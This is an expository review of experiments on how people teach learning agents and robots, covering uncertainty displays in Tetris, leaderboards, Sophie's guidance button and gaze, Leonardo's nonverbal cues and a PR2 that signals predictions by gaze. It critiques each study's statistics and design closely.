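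Li and colleagues found some signs of this. After the early stage of training, people with the uncertainty graph gave feedback on a much wider range of boards than people with the score graph, including many with the stack piled up in the middle. Within the uncertainty group, those who kept to a narrower range had better learners. The researchers also simulated distracted teachers by taking the records of people who saw no graph and adding random praise or blame to some of the placements that had received none. When they added it to 25% of these placements, the retrained learners had about the same final score and average uncertainty as those in the uncertainty group. After the first 400 placements, however, adding it to 50% matched the group's uncertainty better, and Li and colleagues suggest that teachers became more distracted once the learner stopped improving. The simulation shows that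 random feedback could produce the lower scores, but it doesn't establish that people gave feedback at random.

The results of a personality questionnaire suggest the same thing. Among people who saw the uncertainty graph and completed the questionnaire, those who scored higher on empathy trained worse learners (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). They may have been the keenest to relieve the learner's apparent doubt. But this was one of 24 correlations the researchers calculated, and they had predicted the opposite.

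Li and colleagues sum up their explanation with the management saying "you get what you measure", meaning that people try to improve whatever number they can see. A Tetris teacher can raise the score only by getting the learner to play better, so teachers who saw the score graph worked on improving its play. Teachers who saw the uncertainty graph could improve it by pressing keys. They also got an immediate response, which was missing from the kitchen game, where people gave up on object rewards that seemed to do nothing.

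Showing uncertainty could still be useful with a different measure. Li and colleagues chose a simple one that they expected to produce as much feedback as possible, and it did. A graph that fell only when the program's predictions became more accurate would give people no reason to give feedback at random.

### Competing with other teachers

If people try to improve the number they see, comparing it with other people's should motivate them further. Li, Hung and colleagues (2014), in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, tested this with 85 people on Facebook, split into four groups. The first saw no score, and the second saw only their own learner's score. The third also saw a leaderboard of their friends and other players, and the fourth had the leaderboard and notifications about their position.

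People with a leaderboard trained for longer and gave more feedback, and their learners played better. The notifications raised the average training time further but did not improve the learners. The median training time was lower with notifications, so a few very persistent people probably account for the higher average. People who moved the mouse over the leaderboard more often also had better learners (r = 0.72 without notifications and 0.67 with them), but those whose learners were doing well may have enjoyed looking at it more.

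A much larger experiment, at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, found no significant benefit to the learner from showing teachers how others were scoring. In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015), 561 visitors, 352 of them children, trained a program to play a version of Super Mario. Everyone saw a graph of their own learner's score, and some also saw the scores and ranking of the family or friends they had come with. Those who saw the others' scores gave slightly more feedback (p = 0.05), but their learners did not do significantly better (p = 0.30). The pattern was the same in two further groups, who were asked to use facial expressions as well as keys, though the evidence for more feedback was weaker (p = 0.15). Because every group had a score graph, the study doesn't test whether having one helps.

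### Judging moves or recommending them

The Tetris and Mario teachers could only judge what the learner had done. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (journal version 2022) examines whether people advise for longer and more accurately if they can recommend actions instead. Twenty students with no background in machine learning each helped a Q-learner learn Mountain Car. Ten judged its last action as right or wrong, and ten told it to accelerate left or right next. They had half a second to respond to each step and stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired. The researchers had told everyone the solution beforehand, which amounts to accelerating in whichever direction the car is already moving.

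The students who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps as those who gave judgements (p = 0.037). They also responded to almost twice the share of the steps they saw, though this difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.11). The paper sets its threshold at 0.1146, which equals the p-value of one of the results it calls significant. The clearest difference was in accuracy, where recommendations matched the best action almost twice as often as judgements did.

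Timing may explain this gap, so it does not necessarily mean that people know better what to do next than whether the last action was right. Suppose the car is rolling right and the untrained program accelerates left. A student presses "wrong", but only after the program has switched to accelerating right, so the feedback marks the correct action as wrong. A student who recommends "right" equally late is still correct, because the best action usually stays the same from one step to the next. The researchers suggest this explanation, and it fits their finding that recommendations were least accurate near the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. TAMER's method of spreading a reward over recent actions might have narrowed the gap. Delay was less of a problem for Tetris teachers because each piece took more than a second to place.

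The program also carried out every recommendation immediately, while a judgement only changed a Q-value. Students who recommended actions tended to feel that the learner followed their advice better (p = 0.1146), which may have encouraged them to continue. Tetris teachers got a similarly quick response when the uncertainty bar fell, but these students saw the learner do what they had asked. The paper does not compare how well the two groups' learners performed, and relies instead on earlier work with simulated teachers, in which learners generally benefited more from recommendations than from judgements.

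## A learner that looks before it acts

Unlike the students who guided the Mountain Car program, Sophie's first teachers had no way to tell Sophie what to do next. Most of them used the reward slider at least once to point out what Sophie should pick up, but the program treated the hint as praise for whatever Sophie had just done. In 2006, Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate button for guidance, then changed Sophie so that teachers could see when it needed guidance.

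### A button for guidance

In the new version of the kitchen game, players still gave rewards with the left mouse button. They used the right button to draw a yellow square, and placing the square on an object sent the program a guidance message about that object. The instructions described this as a way to tell Sophie, "Pay attention to this!" Players could no longer attach rewards to objects.

Before each action, Sophie now waited 1.5 seconds for guidance. If the teacher clicked on an object, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved that object, whatever their Q-values. Otherwise, Sophie chose among the actions with the highest Q-values, as before. A click changed what Sophie tried but did not change any Q-value. When a click on the tray led Sophie to pick it up, the praise that followed went to the right action.

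Thomaz first tried the button alone on a shorter task with no stirring, training ten learners with guidance and ten without. Thomaz rewarded or punished every action and, in the guidance sessions, also clicked on the right object at every opportunity. The learners needed an average of 92.6 actions with guidance and 151.5 without it, or 39% fewer. This shows how much guidance can help when a consistent expert gives it.

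Ordinary players also did much better with the button.

| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816.44 | 368 | −55% |
| Runs needed to learn the task | 28.52 | 14.6 | −49% |
| Failed runs | 18.89 | 11.8 | −38% |
| Different states visited | 124.44 | 62.7 | −50% |
| Share of time in useful states | 60.3% | 72.4% | +12.1 points |

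All five differences are significant at the 0.01 level in one-tailed tests. A state counts as useful if it lies on a route to the cake that never repeats a state and is at most 25% longer than the shortest one. MacQuarrie, summarizing the 2008 journal paper, reports that participants needed 39% fewer actions, but in the 2006 thesis that figure is for Thomaz's own sessions.

These measures count actions and runs, not minutes. With guidance, the 368 actions included a 1.5-second pause each, about nine minutes in total. Assuming the feedback-only version had no such pause, guidance saved time only if each action took more than about 1.2 seconds apart from the pause. It probably did, because Sophie also had to wait for a reward after acting.

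The learner can learn faster when teachers have a suitable way to say what they mean. But the teachers still had to guess when to say it, because Sophie paused for the same 1.5 seconds whether it had one obvious choice or no basis for choosing.

### How Sophie showed its options

Thomaz and Breazeal replaced the fixed pause with a series of looks. Before each action, the program collects every action whose Q-value is within a set margin of the highest. Sophie then looks for one second at the object each of these actions involves. If the teacher clicks on an object, Sophie acts on it, and otherwise the program picks an action itself.

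Suppose Sophie is facing the shelf with the following Q-values, and the margin is 0.05.

| Action | Q-value | Within 0.05 of the highest? | Sophie's look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the bowl | 0.51 | Yes | One second at the bowl |
| Pick up the tray | 0.50 | Yes | One second at the tray |
| Pick up the flour | 0.48 | Yes | One second at the flour |
| Turn left | 0.47 | Yes | None, because turning involves no object |
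| Pick up the eggs | 0.10 | No | None |

Sophie looks around for three seconds. Suppose it then picks up the bowl and the teacher sends a reward of 1. If nothing of value follows, the Q-value of picking up the bowl rises to 0.51 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.657. The next time Sophie is in this state, no other action's Q-value is within 0.05 of the highest, so it looks at the bowl for one second and picks it up.

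In the online version of the game, Sophie never had more than five actions to choose from. It could therefore spend five seconds looking when all five were tied, but one second at most when it had a clear favourite. As Sophie learned, it looked less and moved faster.

The teacher can tell from a single look what Sophie is about to do. Several looks show that Sophie has no clear preference, and which objects it is considering. The teacher can also see some learning that would not show in Sophie's actions alone. If Sophie has three tied options and the teacher punishes one, Sophie looks at only two objects when it returns to that state, even if its next action is wrong again.

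People are well equipped to use this kind of signal. In their review *Social Eye Gaze in Human-Robot Interaction*, Admoni and Scassellati (2017) cite evidence that the human brain has dedicated pathways for interpreting eyes. They also warn that results from one robot may not apply to another, because some have moving eyes and eyelids and others can only turn their heads. Sophie is a simple cartoon figure that turns towards an object to look at it.

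The signal shows which object is involved but not which action. The imaginary robot that can either grasp a cup or nudge it would look at the cup in both cases, so its teacher couldn't tell which action it preferred.

Near-tied Q-values are also an imperfect measure of whether Sophie needs help. At the start of training, every Q-value is 0 and Sophie looks at everything because it has learned nothing. Later, it may look at both the flour and the eggs because either is a good thing to fetch next. Sophie behaves the same way in both cases, but a click is useful only in the first.

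Sophie can also make a mistake without first showing uncertainty. If a late reward has given a high Q-value to using the eggs on the oven, Sophie will look at the oven once and then cause a disaster. A teacher who waited for signs of uncertainty would miss this, but one who understood that the look announces the next action would have a second to click on something else.

More recent learners have the same weakness. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) examined a simulated driving program that asks for a human demonstration when the variance of its possible actions exceeds a threshold. The variance failed to predict one safety violation, and at another moment it triggered a request for help while the program was driving correctly. According to the paper, a fixed threshold also adapts poorly to changes in the program's policy.

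Li and colleagues later showed Tetris teachers an uncertainty graph, and the teachers could lower its bar by pressing any feedback key. Sophie's gaze avoids this problem, because a guidance click doesn't shorten Sophie's looks when it leaves the Q-values unchanged. But a reward can shorten them even when the teacher rewards the wrong action, so a teacher who found the looking tedious could stop much of it by praising the first thing Sophie did.

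### When the teachers gave guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal put the game online, and more than 75 people played it. Players were told that the goal was to get Sophie to bake a cake on its own, and that they could help only by sending messages with the mouse. Both groups could give feedback and guidance, but one group's Sophie waited equally long before every action, while the other's looked at its options before acting. The researchers then counted Sophie's available options each time a player gave guidance.

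They described Sophie as having low uncertainty when it had three near-tied options or fewer, and high uncertainty when it had three or more.

| Share of a player's guidance | Without gaze | With gaze | One-tailed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when Sophie had three options or fewer | 85% | 79% | t(51) = −2.22, p = 0.015 |
| Given when Sophie had three options or more | 36% | 48% | t(51) = 1.96, p = 0.027 |

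Players who could see Sophie's looks gave a smaller share of their guidance when Sophie was fairly sure and a larger share when it was unsure. This is direct evidence about teaching because it measures when the players gave guidance, rather than how well they thought they understood the learner.

The percentages in each column add up to more than 100 because guidance given at exactly three options counts twice. Without gaze they add up to 121, so 21% of guidance must have come at exactly three options. With gaze, the figure is 27%. Subtracting these gives three separate classes:

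| Near-tied options when the player gave guidance | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

The drop from 85% to 79% is therefore the same result as a rise from 15% to 21% at four or five options, and the rise from 36% to 48% is the same result as a drop from 64% to 52% at one or two options. The two tests measure opposite ends of a single distribution, so they are not independent confirmations.

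Both are also one-tailed. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.03 and 0.054, the second of which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even with gaze, about half of the guidance came when Sophie had only one or two options. Some of it may have been very useful, since a player who saw Sophie look only at the wrong object had good reason to step in. Sophie may also have spent most of its time with few options.

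The second possibility matters because these are shares of the guidance players gave, not of the chances they had to give it. A player might click during 30% of Sophie's pauses and ignore its gaze completely. If Sophie pauses 200 times and is unsure during 40 of those pauses, the player clicks 60 times, and 12 of those clicks (20%) come when Sophie is unsure. A second player might follow the same rule but stop after 100 pauses, with Sophie again unsure during 40. This player clicks 30 times, and 12 of those clicks come when Sophie is unsure, so the share doubles to 40% even though both players teach the same way.

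This could have happened in the experiment. A Sophie that looks at five objects before acting is slow, so some players may have stopped after fewer actions, while it was still often unsure. Dividing the guidance given in each situation by the number of times Sophie was in that situation would show whether this happened.

Another problem with the comparison is that the experiment changed both Sophie's gaze and the time players had to click, since the gaze gave them more time exactly when Sophie was unsure. Thomaz and Breazeal intended this delay both to invite guidance and to leave room for it, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe the extra time as part of how the mechanism works.

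Suppose a player never notices where Sophie is looking and has a 10% chance of clicking in any given second. If Sophie always waits 1.5 seconds, this player clicks during about 15% of pauses, however many options there are. If Sophie looks for one second when it has one option and five seconds when it has five, the player clicks during 10% of the short pauses and 41% of the long ones. The guidance shifts towards uncertain moments even though the player's mental model has not changed.

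A designer who only wants better-timed guidance doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because a longer pause is easy to add. But the answer matters for the claim that players came to understand Sophie better. To test that, researchers would need a version of Sophie that pauses for just as long but stares straight ahead, and perhaps another that looks at random objects, much as Vollmer and colleagues varied their humanoid robot's gaze in 2014.

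### Whether Sophie learned faster

The thesis reports when players gave guidance to learners with and without gaze, but not whether the learners with gaze needed fewer actions, runs or failures than those with guidance alone. The large drop from 816 actions to 368 came from adding the guidance button, in a comparison that did not involve gaze.

The two results are easy to confuse, and accounts of the work have often claimed more than the gaze experiment showed. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) write that a learner's gaze lets people give more informative rewards, "thus speeding up learning". The experiment measured the placement of guidance, which is a different message from a reward, and it did not measure learning speed. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also say that the gaze made the learner's exploration more efficient. The MIT Media Lab recommends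 using gaze to show intended actions and says that a learner designed around people's habits learns "more quickly and effectively". That is true of the guidance button and of the version in which Sophie undid punished actions, but the gaze experiment does not support it.

Other accounts stay closer to the result. MacQuarrie, summarizing the 2008 journal paper, writes that players who saw Sophie's gaze gave less guidance when Sophie was certain and more when it was uncertain, and mentions faster learning only for other changes to the game. In *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, Breazeal (2009) also writes that people offer more guidance when a robot's gaze conveys uncertainty.

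Better-placed guidance would plausibly help Sophie learn, but a rough calculation suggests the benefit would be modest. Suppose exactly one of the near-tied options is right, Sophie would otherwise choose among them at random, and a click always leads it to the right one. A click then raises the chance of a correct choice from 50% to 100% when there are two options, and from 20% to 100% when there are five. For players with gaze, about 12 more of every 100 clicks came when Sophie had at least three options. Under these assumptions, that difference would add between about 2.5 and 9 correct choices per 100 clicks.

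Looking also adds time. Early in training, when most Q-values are tied, Sophie might spend four or five seconds looking before a single action, instead of 1.5 seconds waiting. It could therefore learn the task in fewer actions but take longer. The game logged the time of every action, look and finished cake, so its records had the data needed to compare both the number of actions and the time taken.

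*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a broader survey by Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, finds that robots that communicate what they have learned can get better teaching and more trust from people. Sophie's gaze supports the third of the four claims set out at the start, that teaching improves, with the reservations about time and opportunity. But it leaves the fourth claim, that the machine learns faster, untested.

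### Leonardo and the three buttons

An earlier experiment with a physical robot came closer to measuring what the learner gained. In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (2005), Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues asked people to teach the names of three coloured buttons to Leonardo, a furry humanoid with an expressive face. The teachers used speech and pointing instead of rewards. They had to name each button, check that Leonardo knew the names, get it to switch on all three buttons and tell it that the task was finished.

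Leonardo could not speak. It ran without a hidden human operator, so it made real mistakes. Its cameras sometimes missed a pointing gesture, for example when the person wore long sleeves or pointed too quickly, and its speech recognition sometimes got a phrase wrong.

The researchers recruited 21 people on campus, none of whom had met the robot, Leonardo. They excluded two sessions in which Leonardo malfunctioned badly and one in which the participant lost track of the task and played with the robot. That left nine people in each of two groups.

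| Situation | Leonardo with extra cues | Leonardo without them |
|---|---|---|
| The person points to a button | Looks at the button it has registered | Looks straight ahead |
| The person moves | Follows the person with its gaze | Looks straight ahead |
| It fails to understand | Shrugs and looks puzzled | Does nothing |
| Between actions | Blinks and shifts its posture | Stays still |
| The person asks a yes/no question | Nods or shakes its head | Nods or shakes its head |
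| It is about to press or point to a button | Looks at the button | Looks at the button |

The experiment tests whether people benefit from seeing what the robot has noticed and whether it is confused. It does not test the effect of signalling the next action by gaze, as Sophie did, because both versions of the robot looked at a button before pressing it.

Gaze helped people catch a mistake before it caused others. A teacher might point to the blue button and name it, but Leonardo registers the red one. With the extra cues, Leonardo looks at the red button, so the teacher can see the mistake at once. Some people then quickly pointed to the red button and named that instead, so that Leonardo attached the right name to the button it was looking at. Others kept pointing at the blue button until the robot looked at it, and lowered their hand when the robot made eye contact again.

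Without those cues, the teacher doesn't discover the same mistake until they ask Leonardo to press the blue button and it presses the red one. By then the teacher has named several buttons and cannot easily tell which lesson failed, whether the robot misheard the name or missed the gesture, or whether it misheard the latest request. Breazeal and colleagues noticed that people in this group often tried to look into Leonardo's eyes to see whether it was responding.

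Thomaz gives the following results in the 2006 thesis.

| Average per session | With extra cues | Without them | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 105 seconds | 176 seconds | 0.082 |
| The same, in sessions with at most one error | 90 seconds | 82 seconds | Not reported |
| The same, in sessions with two or more errors | 112 seconds | 293 seconds | 0.008 |
| Time to name the buttons | 57 seconds | 125 seconds | 0.086 |
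| Requests to point to a named button | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.015 |

The requests to point are the clearest sign that teaching changed. People who could see what Leonardo had noticed rarely asked it to show that it knew a button. The others asked almost seven times on average, because they could not see whether a lesson had worked and needed to check. Even in sessions with at most one error, people without the cues asked 4.9 times on average, compared with 0.67 for people with them.

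The difference in total time is less certain. Its p-value matches a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.16. Times also varied much more in the group without the cues (a standard deviation of 140.9 seconds, compared with 38 in the group with them). With nine people per group, a few very long sessions can account for most of the gap between the averages.

The cues seem to have slowed people down when little went wrong. In sessions with at most one error, naming the buttons took 41 seconds with the cues and 25 without. People without the cues had no eye contact to wait for, so they pointed and spoke at a normal human pace. This was faster than Leonardo could reliably follow, but when its cameras happened to keep up, those people finished sooner.

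The most striking figures, 112 and 293 seconds, come from sessions with at least two errors. Judging from the averages, there were only six such sessions with the cues and four without. The researchers also did not control how many errors each session had, and the cues could affect that number, because a teacher who corrects one misunderstanding early avoids the later ones that follow from it. The most errors in any session was 11 without the cues and 6 with them.

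So the study may be comparing people who had two or three separate mishaps with people whose first mishap led to many more. Preventing those further mishaps would still be a benefit of the cues, but the size of the gap would not show how much the cues help with a given number of errors. To measure that, researchers could make Leonardo miss the same gestures at the same points in every session.

The split also depends on how researchers count errors. The 2005 paper divides what appears to be the same set of sessions into three groups. Overall, people took an average of 101 seconds with the cues and 175 without them. In the group with at most one error, people with the cues were faster, at 64 seconds compared with 82, whereas in the thesis they were slower. In the group with more than four errors, the times were 118 seconds with the cues and 401 without. In both versions, the advantage of the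 cues was greatest when there were many errors.

The cues were tested together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from gaze. People could tell from the robot's gaze when it had missed a gesture, and from its shrug when it had misheard them. Without the shrug, they could not tell whether the robot had misunderstood them, had missed its turn or was just slow, and the sessions had awkward pauses. The blinking and shifts of posture gave people no information about the lesson, but may have made them more patient or attentive. Removing one cue at a time would separate these effects, but it would take far more than 18 sessions.

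In one session, Leonardo accidentally nodded just after the person had named a button. The person took this as confirmation that the robot had learned the name, and needed longer than usual to discover that it had not.

The questionnaire supports the idea that the cues changed people's mental models, but its evidence is self-reported. Those who saw the cues said that they understood the robot's state and abilities better (t(11) = −1.88, p < 0.05) and that it was clearer when the robot was confused or had understood (t(11) = −1.77, p = 0.05). These tests again appear to be one-tailed. The two groups did not differ in how effective they thought the interaction had been. Nobody tested whether people's beliefs about Leonardo were correct, although the early corrections suggest that some were.

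The experiment also provides limited evidence about learning. Every session in the analysis ended with the task complete, so the advantage of the cues was that Leonardo learned the names sooner. Attaching a name to a button is also much simpler than learning a long sequence of actions from rewards, where a teacher may not know which of many Q-values is wrong.

In later work, people taught Leonardo to operate a control panel with a lever, a toggle and a button. Breazeal reports that the teachers waited for eye contact before giving more guidance, matched their guidance to whatever the robot was looking at, or pointed to redirect its gaze. In *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Cakmak (2009) found that another robot, Junior, could also use transparency to reduce the effect of errors.

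### Movement as a sign of the next action

A robot arm without eyes can still show what it is about to do by how it moves. Researchers call a movement legible if an observer can quickly tell where it is going, usually because the robot exaggerates its path towards the goal. A predictable movement takes the short, efficient path that people would expect if they already knew the goal. If two holes are close together, for example, the predictable path to one looks much like the predictable path to the other until the last moment, while a legible path swings out early towards the correct side.

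*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* compared these with a third kind, illegible movement, in which the arm first heads towards a place other than its target. The arm placed 64 coloured shapes in matching holes, and the participant supervising it could push it towards a different hole. The arm was on course to succeed in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. The researchers told participants that the arm was learning from their corrections, but it was following a script.

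The earlier finding that people are more sensitive to a competent robot's mistakes held when the arm's movements were legible (p = 0.0015) or predictable (p = 0.0055). The paper's abstract reports no such difference for illegible movements. People may have to recognise where the arm is going before its past performance can affect whether they step in.

But people were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent arm (p < 0.0001) and to give unnecessary ones to the competent arm (p = 0.0171). The researchers had expected the opposite. They thought people would trust the competent arm too much and miss some of its mistakes, and would distrust the incompetent one and correct it needlessly.

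Perhaps they grew tired of an arm that was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts, or decided that correcting it was pointless, since the arm would have shown no improvement if its script ignored their corrections. Either way, a learner that seems hopeless may get less help than it needs, even if its teacher can see what it is about to do. Sophie's players could at least see it look less often as they taught it.

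## A robot that looks where it expects an object to go

Sophie and Leonardo acted during their lessons, so their teachers could watch what they did. A robot that learns from demonstrations mostly stands still while the teacher does the task, and the teacher may show it where ten objects belong before finding out whether it has learned anything. Habibian and colleagues point out that robot arms used to replay a recorded movement almost exactly. Newer ones apply what they have learned to situations that nobody showed them, which makes their behavior harder for a teacher to predict.

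A teacher can stop and test the robot, but this interrupts the lesson. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (2019), Huang and colleagues had the robot respond during the demonstration instead. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot looks at the bin where it expects the object to go. If the robot looks at the wrong bin, the teacher can see what it has not yet learned and choose the next object accordingly.

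### How the robot predicts the next placement

The robot has to learn a sorting rule that only the teacher knows. It describes each possible placement by features, such as the object's distance from the bin and whether their shapes match. A candidate rule is a set of weights, θ, for these features. The robot gives each rule a probability, b(θ), and these probabilities make up its belief.

The robot assumes that the teacher usually, but not always, follows the correct rule. If the teacher is holding object s and the rule is θ, the probability of placement a is proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)). Here Q(s,a) is the value of the placement under that rule, and a higher β means that the robot expects fewer mistakes. To make its prediction, the robot averages over all the rules:

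P(a) = Σ b(θ) × P(a | s, θ)

The robot turns to look at the bin with the highest P(a), moving at that fraction of its top speed, so a slower turn signals less confidence. After the teacher places the object, the robot multiplies each rule's probability by the probability of that placement under the rule, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the objects lie in two rings around three bins, and the robot considers only two rules. The first rule is that every object goes in the nearest bin. The second rule, which is correct, is that inner objects go in the nearest bin and outer objects go in the bin with the same shape. The robot starts out 80% sure of the wrong rule. The teacher picks up an outer object that is nearest to bin 1 but has the same shape as bin 2.

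| Rule | Belief before | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Belief after the teacher chooses bin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the nearest bin | 80% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 18% |
| Outer objects by shape | 20% | 5% | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| Robot's prediction | | 73% | 22% | 5% | |

The robot turns to bin 1 at 73% of its top speed. The teacher puts the object in bin 2, and the probability the robot assigns to the correct rule rises to 0.18/0.22, or about 82%. If the teacher picks up a similar object next, the robot will look at the correct bin.

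An inner object would not have had this effect. Both rules put it in the nearest bin, so the robot turns there at 90% of its top speed and its belief stays the same. A teacher who shows only inner objects will see only quick, correct looks, even though the robot would put many of the outer objects in the wrong bin.

An observer who could judge the robot's speed exactly would also know whether it looked at bin 1 because of a strong belief or on nearly even odds. If the robot gave each rule a 50% chance, it would look at bin 1 or bin 2 at 47.5% of its top speed.

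### Simulated teachers

Huang and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated teachers, with 3 bins, 50 objects and 3 features. A teacher with a perfect model of the robot would not need the signal, so the researchers gave the robot properties the teacher did not know about. Their most sophisticated teacher knew how the robot updated its belief but considered several possible robots, which differed in where they started or which features they used. After each look, the teacher raised the probability of the robots that would have looked there at that speed, then chose the object it expected to improve the robot's accuracy most.

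| What the teacher does not know about the robot | Can the robot learn the task? | Does the signal improve the choice of examples? | Does it improve the teacher's estimate of the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It starts with a strong belief in a wrong rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It lacks a feature that the rule needs | No | No | Yes |
| It learns a separate rule for each bin | No | No | Yes |

The signal helped teachers give better examples only when the robot began with a wrong belief, because better examples can correct a belief but can't give the robot a feature it lacks. In the other two cases, the signal still showed the teacher that teaching was not working. Without the signal, simulated teachers greatly overestimated what the robot had learned.

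These teachers had an advantage over people because the list of robots they considered always included the real one. They could work out that the robot lacked a feature by checking which robot on the list would have looked where this one did. A person may never suspect that a robot cannot take shape into account.

### Eighty-seven people and a virtual learner

Huang and colleagues then recruited 87 people on Mechanical Turk to teach a virtual character the two-ring rule from the example. When a person clicked on an object, the program moved it to the correct bin. The researchers asked people to use as few examples as possible while making sure the character learned the rule.

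Everyone taught twice, first without the signal and then with it. The signal was more explicit than a glance, because the character moved to the bin it predicted and announced that the object belonged there. After the object went into its bin, the character said whether its prediction had been wrong.

The researchers randomly assigned people to teach one of three learners. One began with no preference among 1,024 candidate rules, one strongly favoured the nearest bin for everything, and one could not use shape at all. Another group taught the nearest-bin learner with a character that always moved at the same speed.

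| Learner | Objects that teachers chose when they had the signal | Teachers' final estimates | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No initial preference | No increase in outer objects reported | More accurate for both rings | No difference |
| Strong preference for the nearest bin | More outer objects | No significant improvement reported | Higher |
| Unable to use shape | More outer objects | More accurate for the outer ring | Lower |

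The clearest evidence that the signal affected teaching is the change in which objects people chose (F(1,85) = 31.49, p < 0.0001). Teachers chose more outer objects for two of the learners, and both of those learners had trouble with the outer ring, so people were choosing examples where the learner was failing.

The researchers measured the teachers' mental models by asking them afterwards how well the learner understood each part of the rule and comparing their answers with its real accuracy. With the signal, teachers became more confident in the learner that could learn both parts (p = 0.004 for each) and better at recognising that the learner without shape had not learned the outer part (p = 0.0003).

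For the learner that favoured the nearest bin, teaching and learning improved, but the tests detected no improvement in the teachers' final estimates. Their mental models may still have changed. The signal improved estimates that were far off without it, and teachers of this learner may have had less to correct. They also gave their estimates only at the end, so a belief that changed halfway through and led them to choose different objects would not show up.

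Unlike the gaze experiment with Sophie, this study measured what the learner gained. The effect of the signal on accuracy depended on the learner (F(2,1925) = 29.74, p < 0.0001). However, 87 people each taught twice, which gives only 174 sessions, so a test with 1,925 degrees of freedom seems to treat many measurements from the same session as independent. This can make a p-value much too small.

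The researchers also did not vary the order of the two rounds, because they thought people who saw the signal first would work out how the character learned and use this knowledge in the round without the signal. They gave everyone a practice task and a quiz on the sorting rule beforehand. People may still have taught better the second time because they had more practice. But practice alone would not explain why accuracy rose for one learner, stayed the same for another and fell for the third.

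Accuracy may have fallen because people kept trying to help. People who could see that the learner without access to shape was failing gave it significantly more examples, mostly to try to teach it about the outer ring. Without shape, the learner has to fit these examples using some other feature, and it may lose part of the nearest-bin rule that works for inner objects. The simulations suggested that teachers would benefit from knowing when to stop, but these people took longer to give up. They were also less willing to teach the character again (p = 0.0011).

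Showing confidence through speed made no detectable difference to which objects people chose, how many they used or how well the learner did. People who saw a constant speed tended to overestimate the learner on outer objects, perhaps because they assumed it was always equally confident. But they found it easier to know when to stop (p = 0.0059).

### Half the PR2's teachers misread its gaze

The next test used a real robot, the PR2, which silently turned its head towards the bin it predicted. Huang and colleagues had 17 students teach it the same rule with real objects. Each student picked up an object, showed it to the robot, saw where the robot looked and then put the object in the correct bin. The robot always began with a strong preference for the nearest bin, because the signal had helped most in that case online. The students again taught first without the signal and then with it,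 and they knew the researchers had reset the robot in between.

Nobody told the students what the gaze meant. Nine realised it had to do with the robot's beliefs about the rule. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object had come from or acknowledging the demonstration. When the robot looked down at the bin in front of it, the movement resembled a nod.

| Change with gaze | Nine who understood it | Eight who did not |
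|---|---|---|
| Share of outer objects | Higher (p < 0.02) | No significant change |
| Error in estimating what the robot knew | Smaller for the inner ring only (p = 0.0035) | No significant change |
| Robot's accuracy | Higher (p = 0.01) | No significant change |
| Number of examples | No significant change | No significant change |
| "Easy to tell what the robot knows" | Higher (p < 0.0001) | Higher (p = 0.049) |
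| "Easy to know when to stop" | Higher (p = 0.0051) | Higher (p = 0.036) |

The last two rows show a risk of ambiguous signals. The eight people who misread the gaze also felt better informed, although their estimates of the robot had not become detectably more accurate. Someone who mistakes the gaze for a nod may well conclude that the lesson is going fine when the robot has just looked at the wrong bin. Greater familiarity with the task could also have raised these ratings in the second round.

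Comparing these two groups gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups would, because students who worked out what the gaze meant may have been more attentive, and attentive people may improve more with practice. The researchers also tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ. They treat the results as trends because the sample was small and included only students.

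Almost nobody noticed that the head turned at different speeds, though researchers had reason to expect that people would. *Dance2Hesitate*, a 2026 paper on hesitant robot movements, describes work by Hough and Schlangen in which observers judged a simple robot's uncertainty more reliably when the robot expressed it in how it carried out an action. But to judge confidence from the speed of a single turn, the PR2's teachers had to remember how fast the head could move. A pause might be easier to notice, and according to *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), hesitation is the form of uncertain movement that researchers have studied most directly. Sophie's method of looking at each option, one after another, would also show the teacher which bins the robot was considering.

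### Does it help to explain the gaze beforehand?

In their introduction, Huang and colleagues write that gaze has stronger effects when people know explicitly what signal to expect. Their PR2 study compares students who worked out what the gaze meant with students who did not, and they leave explaining it explicitly to future work. A simple experiment would be to explain the gaze to half of the teachers, chosen at random.

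Two papers about an industrial robot arm come closer to an answer. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, asked 42 people to predict which of six coloured squares the arm would move to. The robot's screen showed a pair of simple eyes to a third of them, arrows to another third and nothing to the rest. The eyes and arrows pointed to the target starting one second before the arm moved, but nobody told the participants this.

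Twenty of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows said they used them only sometimes or never, and neither cue made predictions significantly faster. However, people who saw the eyes looked at the correct square about 0.4 seconds sooner than people who saw a blank screen. They apparently followed the robot's gaze but did not trust it enough to base their answers on it.

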